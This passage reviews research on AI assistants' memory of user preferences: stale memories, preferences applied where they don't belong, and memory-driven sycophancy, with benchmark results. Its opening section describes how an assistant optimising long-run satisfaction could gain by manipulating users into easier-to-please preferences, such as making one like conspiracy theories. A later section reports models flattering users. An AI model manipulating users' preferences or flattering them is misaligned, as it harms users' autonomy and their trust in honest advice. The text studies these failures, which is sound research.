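The real-time version gives an assistant a reason to change people into users who are easier to please, even though it sounds the most respectful because it judges each moment by the person's preferences at the time. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also makes him like them, so each later exposure scores +100. From the third exposure onwards, the total is positive, which favours having converted him.

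The same thing could happen on a smaller scale with restaurants. Suppose our user likes small independent places, which are often full, and a nearby chain always has tables. An assistant trained to maximise the user's satisfaction over a year might do best by praising the chain until the user prefers it. The user would be sincerely content by the end of the year, but would have objected to the plan at the start.

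Carroll and colleagues measure an assistant's influence by comparing a user's preferences with what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. This is hard to do because nobody observes how the same user's preferences would have changed without the assistant. The comparison also doesn't separate good influence from bad, which matters because people go to tutors and therapists partly to be influenced.

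Greater capability has mixed effects when users' preferences can change. An assistant that plans further ahead can find more ways to influence people and has more time to benefit from doing so. But a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which gets the click but later loses the user's trust. Planning further ahead can let the system take that loss into account.

The paper compares eight ways of scoring an assistant, including the three above, and finds a serious fault in each. For example, an assistant could serve the preferences the person would have developed without it, but then it can't help them improve on those. The most cautious proposal allows the assistant to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant:

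$$E_\theta(\text{assistant}) \ge E_\theta(\text{no action}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here E is the expected total score as judged by the person in state θ. Suppose the user said in January, "Don't book anywhere over £40 a head, even if I ask", and in June asks for a £70 restaurant. The January self would rather the assistant did nothing, so the assistant does nothing and the user has to make the booking. The rule avoids harming either self, but if the selves disagree about everything, the assistant never acts.

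These are toy examples in which the assistant knows every preference and how each will change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. A limitation that matters more for Alice is that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's own preferences should change, which her original request was partly about. If she had also said how the assistant should treat a change of mind, such as by making her wait an hour, her instructions would have been clearer.

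The paper is cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, build on that idea. They argue that an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life can't aim to satisfy that person's preferences, since these conflict over time and between settings. They would instead hold it to the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A good human assistant would probably mention the £40 rule, then book the £70 restaurant if the user insisted.

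They also suggest a way to remove the incentive to change the user. A system that aims to maximize its total reward across tasks may steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. If it ranked outcomes within a task but had no preference about which tasks it received, it would have no reason to praise the chain restaurant to get easier bookings later. The authors say it is still unclear how to build such a system at scale.

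Later papers mostly accept this criticism of preferences but disagree about what should replace them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. *Position* (2026) objects to the negotiated standards because the procedure may endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. It proposes a fixed minimum that no negotiation can override. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) restates the case against equating values with preferences and quotes a much more pessimistic view, that alignment is a "quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy". That pessimism seems excessive for requests like a dinner booking, where a user's earlier and later selves seldom disagree much. The standards of a good assistant don't settle every case like Alice's either,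 but a developer can publish them so that users know in advance what the assistant will do when they change their minds.

An assistant can also influence its user without any incentive to. Suppose a user with no view about noise picks the first restaurant on a list 70% of the time, and the assistant lists quiet places first. After ten dinners, about seven bookings will be at quiet places, which looks like a preference for quiet. In the replay of its user study, CAPTURE counted only the user's own words as evidence of a preference. This rule excludes the assistant's suggestions but not the user's choices among them. If the assistant varied the order of its lists and stored each list with the choice, it could later check whether the user had been choosing quiet restaurants or just the first one.

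## Stored preferences that are out of date

A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks it to recommend some gear, and the assistant saves the preference. Months later, the user writes that they broke a leg playing basketball yesterday and asks how to recover. The new message doesn't mention cycling or contradict the old one, but if the user then asks how to get to the office this week, the assistant shouldn't suggest the bike.

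Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, use this example to define an implicit conflict. Let $v$ be an old belief about the user (they cycle to work), $m$ a new message and $K$ everyday knowledge of the world. There is an implicit conflict when

$$m \models_K \neg v$$

and no message has said outright that the belief is wrong. The formula means that the new message and everyday knowledge together imply that the belief no longer holds. "I've stopped cycling" would make the conflict explicit. Either way, the saved belief is now a stale memory: it was true when the assistant stored it and isn't true any more.

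An implicit change is harder to handle than an announced one because the assistant has to infer a consequence that the user had no reason to state.

### Why a search finds the old statement

Suppose that in January our user wrote, "Keep team dinners within ten minutes' walk of the office." In June they asked for help with an email ending the office lease, because everyone now works from home. In September they want a team dinner on Thursday. A search for "team dinner" ranks the January rule far above the June email, because the email is about notice periods and deposits.

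More accurate search doesn't fix this. The old rule matches the request more closely than the lease email does, so a more accurate search will find the rule more reliably and may rank the email lower.

Li and colleagues measured the problem in HorizonBench, which simulates users whose preferences change because of life events. The researchers know which conversation contains each event. For questions about changed preferences, they used a standard word-matching search to pick ten messages from the user's history. The search found the conversation with the event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for ten messages picked at random. Searching by similarity of meaning didn't lead to better answers.

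These methods all search once, using the question as the query. An assistant could instead look at the January rule, see that it depends on there being an office, and search again for news about the office. The second search would probably find the lease email, but it would happen only if the assistant checked whether the rule still applied.

The model could also look for conflicts when the news arrives, by checking which stored entries depend on the office when it reads the lease email in June. It doesn't need to know what the user will ask in September, but with 150 stored entries it must make 150 comparisons for every piece of news, and nearly all the entries will be unaffected.

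### Recognising a change and acting on it

STALE has 400 scenarios, each with an earlier statement and a later one that undermines it. In half of them, both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the later statement is about something else that affects the first, as the broken leg affects the commute. Language models wrote the scenarios and the researchers reviewed them. Each statement appears in its own short conversation, and the two conversations are mixed in with 48 unrelated ones, for a total of about 150,000 tokens.

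Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over the two kinds of conflict:

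| Model | Recognises the change when asked | Rejects the old assumption | Acts on the change unprompted | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

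All of these are far below the 75.1% that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT on its own test of staying current, though the two tests measure different things.

Indirect conflicts, which arise as knock-on effects of a change, were harder than direct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the direct conflicts when asked about them, but 69% of the indirect ones. Even on the direct conflicts, it rejected the old assumption only 30% of the time. When asked, it often recognised that the user had moved to Portland, but it still helped with a request that assumed they lived in Seattle.

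An answer counted as rejecting the assumption if it acknowledged the new situation at all. A model could have passed by writing the maintenance plan and adding "for when your leg has healed". Models may have failed partly because they learn to do what they are asked, and a request for a maintenance plan is easy to carry out as worded. Users often make such requests because they forget what they have told an assistant and assume it will keep track of changes.

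The results partly support the view that capability helps. Of two Qwen models from the same generation, the one with 27 billion parameters scored more than twice as high as the one with nine billion. But GPT-5.4, which is much stronger than Qwen3.5-9B at most things, beat it by only about a point. Size also made little difference on questions with a built-in assumption, where the larger Qwen model scored 3.8% and the smaller one 0.5%.

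Gemini's lead deserves some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. Chao and colleagues checked 240 grades by hand and agreed with 95.8% of them. In eight of the ten disagreements, the grader had been too strict, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. But this check can't show whether the questions are easier for Gemini.

Some of the paper's scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a sensible reader might think they were on holiday.

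### Storing both statements

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem raised the model's score, from 8.7% without a memory system to 17.8%.

When the news arrived, the old statement was among the three most similar entries in LightMem's store in 60.5% of cases. LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so the rest stayed in the store alongside the new statements. For the two kinds of question that mention the old belief, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first more than 80% of the time. When the question assumed the old belief, the answer was wrong in 99% of the cases where the search had found the new evidence.

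In one scenario, the user moves from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model correctly answered that they had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. In the search results for that request, the old entry ranked first and the best entry about Austin ranked tenth.

LightMem found the new evidence much more often than the searches in HorizonBench did. It returned twenty short entries instead of ten messages, and the other conversations in STALE are unrelated to the subject of the conflict. A real user's history contains more conversations on the same subject. Even so, the result shows that finding the new evidence isn't enough if the system adds it as one more fact about the user and still treats the old fact as current.

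Models that read the whole history have a similar weakness. Chao and colleagues measured attention in the two Qwen models and found that they attended to both the old and the new conversation while processing the question. While processing the new conversation, however, they attended little to the old one, so there was little sign that they connected the two before the question came. The models attended relatively more to the new conversation when they answered correctly. The samples were small (up to 20 scenarios per group), and attention doesn't prove what caused an answer.

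### Revising entries when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMEM, to settle conflicts before the user asks anything. It sorts information about a user into ten areas of life, such as health and mobility, work and schedule, and routine and transport. Each area has several slots. The slot for the usual way of commuting normally holds one current value, while the slot for lasting preferences can hold many.

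For the cyclist, the steps are roughly these:

1. CUPMEM reads the new conversation and extracts what it implies about the user's present state. It records that the user can't use one leg, under health and mobility, instead of just logging a basketball accident.
2. It compares this with other entries in the same slot and decides whether to add a new entry, refine or replace an old one, or do nothing.
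3. A language model predicts which other areas the injury might affect. Routine and transport is an obvious one, so CUPMEM collects the old entries there, including the one about cycling. It also collects a limited number of entries from elsewhere in case the prediction missed something.
4. The language model judges each collected entry. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown. "Unknown" fits the commute, because the user probably isn't cycling but hasn't said how they are getting to work.
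5. When a question comes in, CUPMEM lists what the question takes for granted and checks this against the store. If the question assumes something stale, CUPMEM blocks the assumption and answers from the entries that are still active.

The third step matters most for knock-on effects because it looks for old entries that the news might affect, even if they share no words with it. An "unknown" slot could also prompt a clarifying question, such as "How are you getting to work at the moment?"

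CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini recognised 90% of changes when asked and rejected 76.5% of the old assumptions. But on ordinary requests that didn't mention the change, it got only 37.5% right, compared with 63% for Gemini. Users make these requests most often, so a strong model with no memory system would still give better commuting advice than a weak one with CUPMEM. Chao and colleagues didn't combine CUPMEM with a strong model, which might have done better than either.

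The people who built the test also built CUPMEM. They say they finalized the list of areas and slots before the evaluation and didn't use the test scenarios to write it, but they designed CUPMEM after studying how other systems failed on those scenarios. CUPMEM also costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

A bigger problem is that every scenario in STALE contains a change. An assistant that answered every question about the past with "that may no longer be true" would do very well on the direct questions and on those that contain an old assumption, and it would lose no points for doubting entries that were still correct. Most stored entries are usually correct, so even a low error rate can remove many valid ones. Suppose 10 of a user's 150 entries are outdated, and a system removes 90% of those but also 10% of the valid entries. It removes nine bad entries and 14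 good ones. The user then has to repeat things they have already said, which may annoy them more than the occasional outdated suggestion.

CUPMEM can also keep an entry archived for too long. A broken leg heals in a few months, but the system keeps the cycling entry archived until new evidence arrives. If the user never mentions riding again, the assistant may keep planning around an outdated memory of the injury.

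### Life events that change preferences

HorizonBench includes questions about preferences that have changed and preferences that haven't, so a system can't do well by treating every stored preference as out of date. The November 2026 version contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users.

Li and colleagues start from a list of each user's preferences and generate six months of conversations that fit it. Life events occur at a rate based on their survey, and each one changes two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reveal them.

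One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she responds well to stories and images and asks the assistant to keep that style. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The five possible replies include a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which fits her old preference, and a three-step plan, which is the right answer.

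Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which removed nine tenths of about 45,000 candidates. In the remaining questions, the reply that looks best to a model that doesn't know the user is usually wrong, so a model that ignores the history and picks that reply will do worse than chance.

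When the researchers required only three of the five filter models to be wrong, average accuracy over the 25 models was 38.9% instead of about 26%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would disappoint a real user. They are also a poor guide to progress between models. GPT-5 scored 13.5% and the older GPT-4o scored 24.6%, but two of the five filter models came from OpenAI, and the filter may have removed questions that GPT-5 would have gotten right on its first guess.

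Comparing changed with unchanged preferences is more useful because the same filter applied to both. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average (25.1% compared with 27.9%). Most of the errors on HorizonBench must therefore have some other cause, such as failing to find the preference or to see which reply fits it.

Li and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models chose. The old preference accounted for 29.2% of errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. That excess comes almost entirely from the questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. On questions from the other two generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to an even share. With the looser filter, more than half of the wrong answers were the old preference. Models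 seem to choose outdated preferences more often than other wrong answers, but the size of this effect depends heavily on who or what wrote the questions and which ones the filter let through.

Models still had difficulty when the histories were shorter. In another set of questions, each preference had come up within the previous two weeks, and the histories averaged about 95,000 tokens. Average accuracy was 31.4% on unchanged preferences, slightly higher than in the comparable set with longer histories, but 25.7% on changed ones, so the gap between the two was wider.

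### One added sentence

The clearest experiment in HorizonBench tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. Li and colleagues first gave the models the full history. Then they kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300. Finally, they added one sentence to the conversation about the event to have the user state the new preference.

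| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history to the relevant parts helped neither model, though it had helped every model in Chroma's tests, which mostly required recalling facts from past chats. This would make sense if the models here can find the evidence but struggle to draw the conclusion from it. The added sentence stated the conclusion for them, and GPT-6 Astra gained twice as much from it as Gemini did.

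On 195 of the questions, Li and colleagues replaced the sentence with a paraphrase that avoided the wording of the right answer. GPT-6 Astra kept most of its gain, which suggests that the gain did not come only from matching words. They also tried an irrelevant sentence in the same place, saying that after the event the user had finally cleared out their email inbox. This did not help GPT-6 Astra, but it raised Gemini's accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly half of what the real sentence added. Some of Gemini's gain may therefore come from a second mention of the event, which draws attention to it, although the true effect of the inbox sentence could be anywhere from nothing to about nine points.

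To check the intended answers to 60 questions, three annotators who knew what the user had preferred before read the conversation about the event and chose among the five possible preferences. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 86.7% of the time, and all three chose it 70% of the time. So reasonable people would dispute perhaps one answer in seven, and no model should be expected to score much above 86.7%. Disputed answers don't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because on the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer, it got 33.3% right with the full history, while Gemini got 76.2%.

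The annotators' success also shows that the conversations usually contain enough information to infer the change, so a lack of information isn't what holds GPT-6 Astra back. The 35-point difference between two models released within weeks of each other suggests that developers can greatly improve a model's ability to infer such changes. But GPT-6 Astra is one of the most capable models in other respects, so this ability evidently doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable overall.

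Even when the change in preference was stated, GPT-6 Astra answered only about half of the questions correctly. Part of the difficulty is that the replies don't always make clear which preference they reflect. When the two models had to identify the preference from a single reply, they were right about 82% of the time.

Replacing the full history with something shorter mostly made results worse. Li and colleagues gave five older models ten selected messages instead of the full history, and accuracy on changed preferences fell for every model and every selection method. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, and the old preference made up a larger share of the wrong answers than with the full history. Mem0 made almost no difference, with GPT-4.1 scoring 19.9% using it and 19.3% reading the full history.

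GPT-6 Astra and Gemini did worse with their own notes than with the conversations they came from, although they were told to record any preference that had changed and why. Gemini's score fell by 16 points. A model that writes notes has to infer the change without knowing what the user will ask. If it misses the change, it may record the old preference as fact, and whoever reads the notes later has no way to discover the mistake.

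### Keeping the old entry as history

A system that has detected a change still has to handle the old entry. Deleting or overwriting it removes information that users sometimes ask about later. For example, someone who has moved from Sydney to San Francisco may want the name of a Thai restaurant near their old flat.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that never deletes an entry and instead gives it one of four labels. When a user moves away from Sydney, the system labels the entry "lives in Sydney" as superseded. It labels a belief that rested on that entry, such as which restaurants are close to home, as needing verification, and a past decision based on that belief as historical only. Everything else stays active. For a question about the present, the system ranks active entries higher in the search results and superseded ones lower. For a question about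 the past, it does the opposite.

PACMI finds the affected entries by following links. Each entry records which others it depends on, so when one no longer holds, the system can trace the effects without comparing the new information with every stored entry. The idea goes back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s that recorded the reasons for their conclusions. For our user, "Keep team dinners within ten minutes' walk of the office" would link to "The team works in an office", and the lease email would put the rule in doubt. Writing the reason into the preference itself, as in "Wants cheap places while the team is over budget", serves much the same purpose.

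Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases. Each has six stored memories, one piece of news and three questions: one about the present, one that assumes the outdated fact, and one about the past. These are the shares of correct answers for four of the six systems:

| System | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites old entries in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
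| Simplified version of CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Links related notes (modelled on A-Mem) | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Rewriting entries in place did not harm answers to questions about the present, but it removed the information needed to answer more than half of the questions about the past. A system can avoid this loss by including the history in the rewritten entry, as ChatGPT's memory does for trips that are over.

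The simplified CUPMEM leaves out the step that looks for knock-on effects, so its low score doesn't refute Chao and colleagues. The score does suggest that marking an entry as outdated isn't enough to make a model challenge a question that relies on it. Before the model answers, PACMI runs a separate check that compares the question with the superseded entries and, if it finds an outdated assumption, adds the old and current facts to the prompt. Without this check, PACMI's overall score fell from 99% to 83%.

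Tracing the links mattered less. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance. The store held only six memories and five of them went into the prompt, so the news was usually there anyway. Links should be more useful in a store with hundreds of entries, but these cases don't test that.

The links also came from human annotators, and the competing systems didn't get them. A real assistant would have to infer that a rule about walking distance depends on having an office, which is the kind of inference GPT-6 Astra often failed to make in HorizonBench. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the links were supplied, and present their test as a study of what a system can do once it has them.

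### When the current preference is known

All these designs try to tell the model what the user wants now. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps when the assistant has to complete a task. Their agents order deliveries, choose local shops and restaurants, and book travel for 56 simulated users, who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user makes a series of requests and may gain, drop or change a preference between them. The evidence is scattered through conversations and records of what the user browsed, bought and reviewed, and much of this material is irrelevant or misleading.

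Each agent worked in three ways: with the full history, with notes that it kept and revised itself, and with a search over stored records. Average success over four attempts was as follows for a few of the models:

| Model | Full history | Own notes | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
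| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

Notes helped some of the weaker models, probably by sparing them a long and messy history, but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by a few points. A model that reads long texts well loses more from a summary than it gains. Success also tended to fall over a user's series of requests, whether models had the full history or notes. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early mistakes in the notes that carry over into later tasks.

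Chen and colleagues then gave the agents the user's complete and current preferences for each task. The Claude models averaged 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, while most other families stayed below 50%. These figures cover whole tasks, including the use of booking tools, so some failures have nothing to do with preferences. But when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the errors of two DeepSeek models, most involved preferences. The agents often chose a popular or highly rated option over the one that suited the user.

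## Remembered preferences applied where they do not belong

A stored preference can be accurate and up to date and still be wrong for the task. Suppose a user has told an assistant that they like jokes and emojis, and then asks it to write to the tax office about a mistake in their return. They still like jokes, but they don't want any in that letter. Over-application means using a remembered preference where the user wouldn't want it.

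An assistant with no memory would have written the ordinary formal letter the user wanted, so the mistake comes from knowing more about the user. Keeping entries current will not prevent this mistake, because the entry, unlike a stale memory, is already accurate.

### How a preference loses its setting

The problem can start when a system stores a preference. "Make it funny, it's for the team chat" can become "Likes funny messages", just as the remark about the tight budget became "Prefers cheap places". In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) passed remarks about people's private lives through three memory systems, including Mem0. The systems often dropped the context and saved the preference as a general rule.

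Retrieval doesn't filter out the entry, because a request to write a letter and a preference about messages are both about writing. Some assistants skip retrieval and give the model every stored entry at the start of each conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, found that memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing in the store was relevant, and that models then attended to them too much.

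Finally, the model treats the entry as an instruction. Yoon and colleagues examined what reasoning models write before they answer. In one failed case, the model listed a newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as requirements and checked them off without considering whether they suited the reader. The prompt encouraged this, since it followed a template OpenAI used in September 2025, which included the instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

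Dabas and colleagues found something similar inside Llama 3.3 70B, where a remembered fact about the user works partly like an instruction. They compared the model's internal activations when it was told to be hasty with those when it was told to be careful, which gave them a direction for haste. Memories of a user who hates waiting pushed the activations in the same direction. Across the five traits they tested this way, pushing the activations back restored the right choice in 49 of 66 cases where memories had changed it.

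### Letters to officials

BenchPreS, a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, tests whether models over-apply remembered preferences in formal letters. It has 39 combinations of a recipient and a task, such as asking a bank for a loan or resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. Each of ten invented users has five preferences, which cover the assistant's role, its format, its tone, its use of markers such as emojis or bold text, and what it calls the user. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each letter, and the benchmark kept only the cases where they all agreed. On average, 3.3 of the five preferences don't belong in a letter.

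The benchmark measures the share of suitable preferences that a model uses, which should be high, and the share of unsuitable ones, which should be low:

| Model | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86% | 60% |
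| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% |

The average letter from Gemini 3 Pro therefore contained about 1.5 preferences that belonged there and 2.9 that didn't. One letter in the study greeted a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard", and another, to a financial adviser, was full of emojis. With the preferences in memory, the rating for how well Gemini's letters did their job fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5, while GPT-5.2's rating didn't fall.

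Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences better also misapply them more, but their table supports this only weakly. The correlation between correct use and misuse is 0.49, but it drops to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that uses few preferences of any kind. The top six models all used between 86% and 89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misuse ranged from 41% to 86%, so a model can follow preferences well without applying them everywhere.

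Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence for the trade-off. In two model families, turning on reasoning made the models use both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often. The reasoning versions also scored higher on a separate test of instruction following, which fits the idea that models treat preferences as instructions.

Models misused preferences less when the prompt warned them to include only those appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would break the task's norms. Misuse fell from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 53% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 61% to 41% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2. Each model's use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points. With the warning, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version on both measures, so reasoning helps once the model has been told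 to judge each preference.

Gemini went from the worst of these four models to the best, which means it could already identify which preferences were out of place. But the benchmark contains only clear cases, such as emojis in a letter to a court, which most people would agree don't belong there.

### One preference in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on less obvious cases. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The preference should guide the answer when they have plenty of credit on their wristband, but not when they have only enough for the self-serve urn.

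The models first chose among four ready-made replies and later wrote their own:

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 14% | 81% |
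| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply about the coffee in both situations, but when it wrote its own answer for the user who was short of credit, it told them to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. It tried to satisfy the preference without checking whether the preference still mattered. This was typical of the models, which used the preference in both written answers at least 72% of the time even on pairs where they had chosen correctly both times.

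The ready-made replies probably help because they show the model that it can set the preference aside. A user's request doesn't come with such a list, so the written answers are a better guide to ordinary use. On the written answers, the model that was best at choosing among ready-made replies did worse than most of the others, and GPT-6 Astra did no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The written scores are somewhat harsh. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, although many users would be happy with one. Another model judged whether each answer relied on the preference, and counted implicit reliance. The two people who checked a sample of 200 pairs saw a revised version of the situations, so their near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence about the pairs the models received.

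A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, worked less well than the warning in BenchPreS. GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both answers in 54% of pairs, and its share of fully suitable pairs rose only from 18% to 27%. The warning likely worked better because models have learned from many examples what belongs in a formal letter, but must infer what a nearly empty wristband implies.

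### Settings the user never sees

Irrelevant memories can affect the settings an agent chooses when it uses a software tool, which Dabas and colleagues call memory-induced tool drift. Users often never look at these settings, whereas they can delete a joke from a letter before sending it. In the opening example, a user likes to skim novels, and the agent sets the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" when merging a large product catalogue.

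Their benchmark has 105 professional tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. Each comes with five or six memories that reveal one trait from the user's private life: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. The researchers ran each task with no memories, with neutral memories and with the revealing ones. They then counted how many important settings changed for the worse compared with the run without memories.

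Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the important settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with the revealing memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most affected of the eight models, and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest, was the least affected. GPT-5.4 reached 50%.

A few such memories can be enough to cause these errors. On the tasks about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 88% of the settings wrong when a quarter of its memories (one or two in a set of five or six) were revealing, and 89% when all of them were. GPT-5.4's error rate rose more gradually, reaching 31% when all the memories were revealing, though the main results give 48% for what appears to be the same condition.

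Words shared between a memory and a setting's name explain part of the effect. A memory that mentions a "quick" habit makes a model more likely to choose a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between tasks so that no such words matched, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

These percentages are worst cases, because an automated process rewrote each task up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. They don't measure how often drift happens to real users. But real tools have the same weakness. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as vulnerable, and the researchers caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. When the models were free to check the settings with the user first, six of seven did so in 11% of attempts or fewer.

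### Agreeing with the user

Memory can also change what an assistant tells people about themselves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts justify. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether memory increases it in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum. In each conflict, the narrator asks, "Was I wrong?", and forum members had decided that the answer was yes. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the narrator was at fault in any way.

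Without any background on the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations had a much smaller effect on these models, between 2 and 12 points, though they contained everything in the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have increased sycophancy more than the facts about the user did.

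Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern: the conversations raised its rate by 25 points, and the profile made no clear difference. Replacing the conversations with unrelated text still raised the rate by 15 points, so some of the effect does not come from knowing the user. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly under any of these conditions, which suggests that training can prevent the problem.

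Jain and colleagues also had two models explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A model that is better at inferring users' views may therefore slant its explanations more.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief could distort an objective answer. These questions came from an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the result shows that the failure is easy to provoke but doesn't measure how common it is. *OP-Bench* found more deferential wording in answers that used memory, but it counted words such as "really" and "might", which often have nothing to do with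 agreeing.

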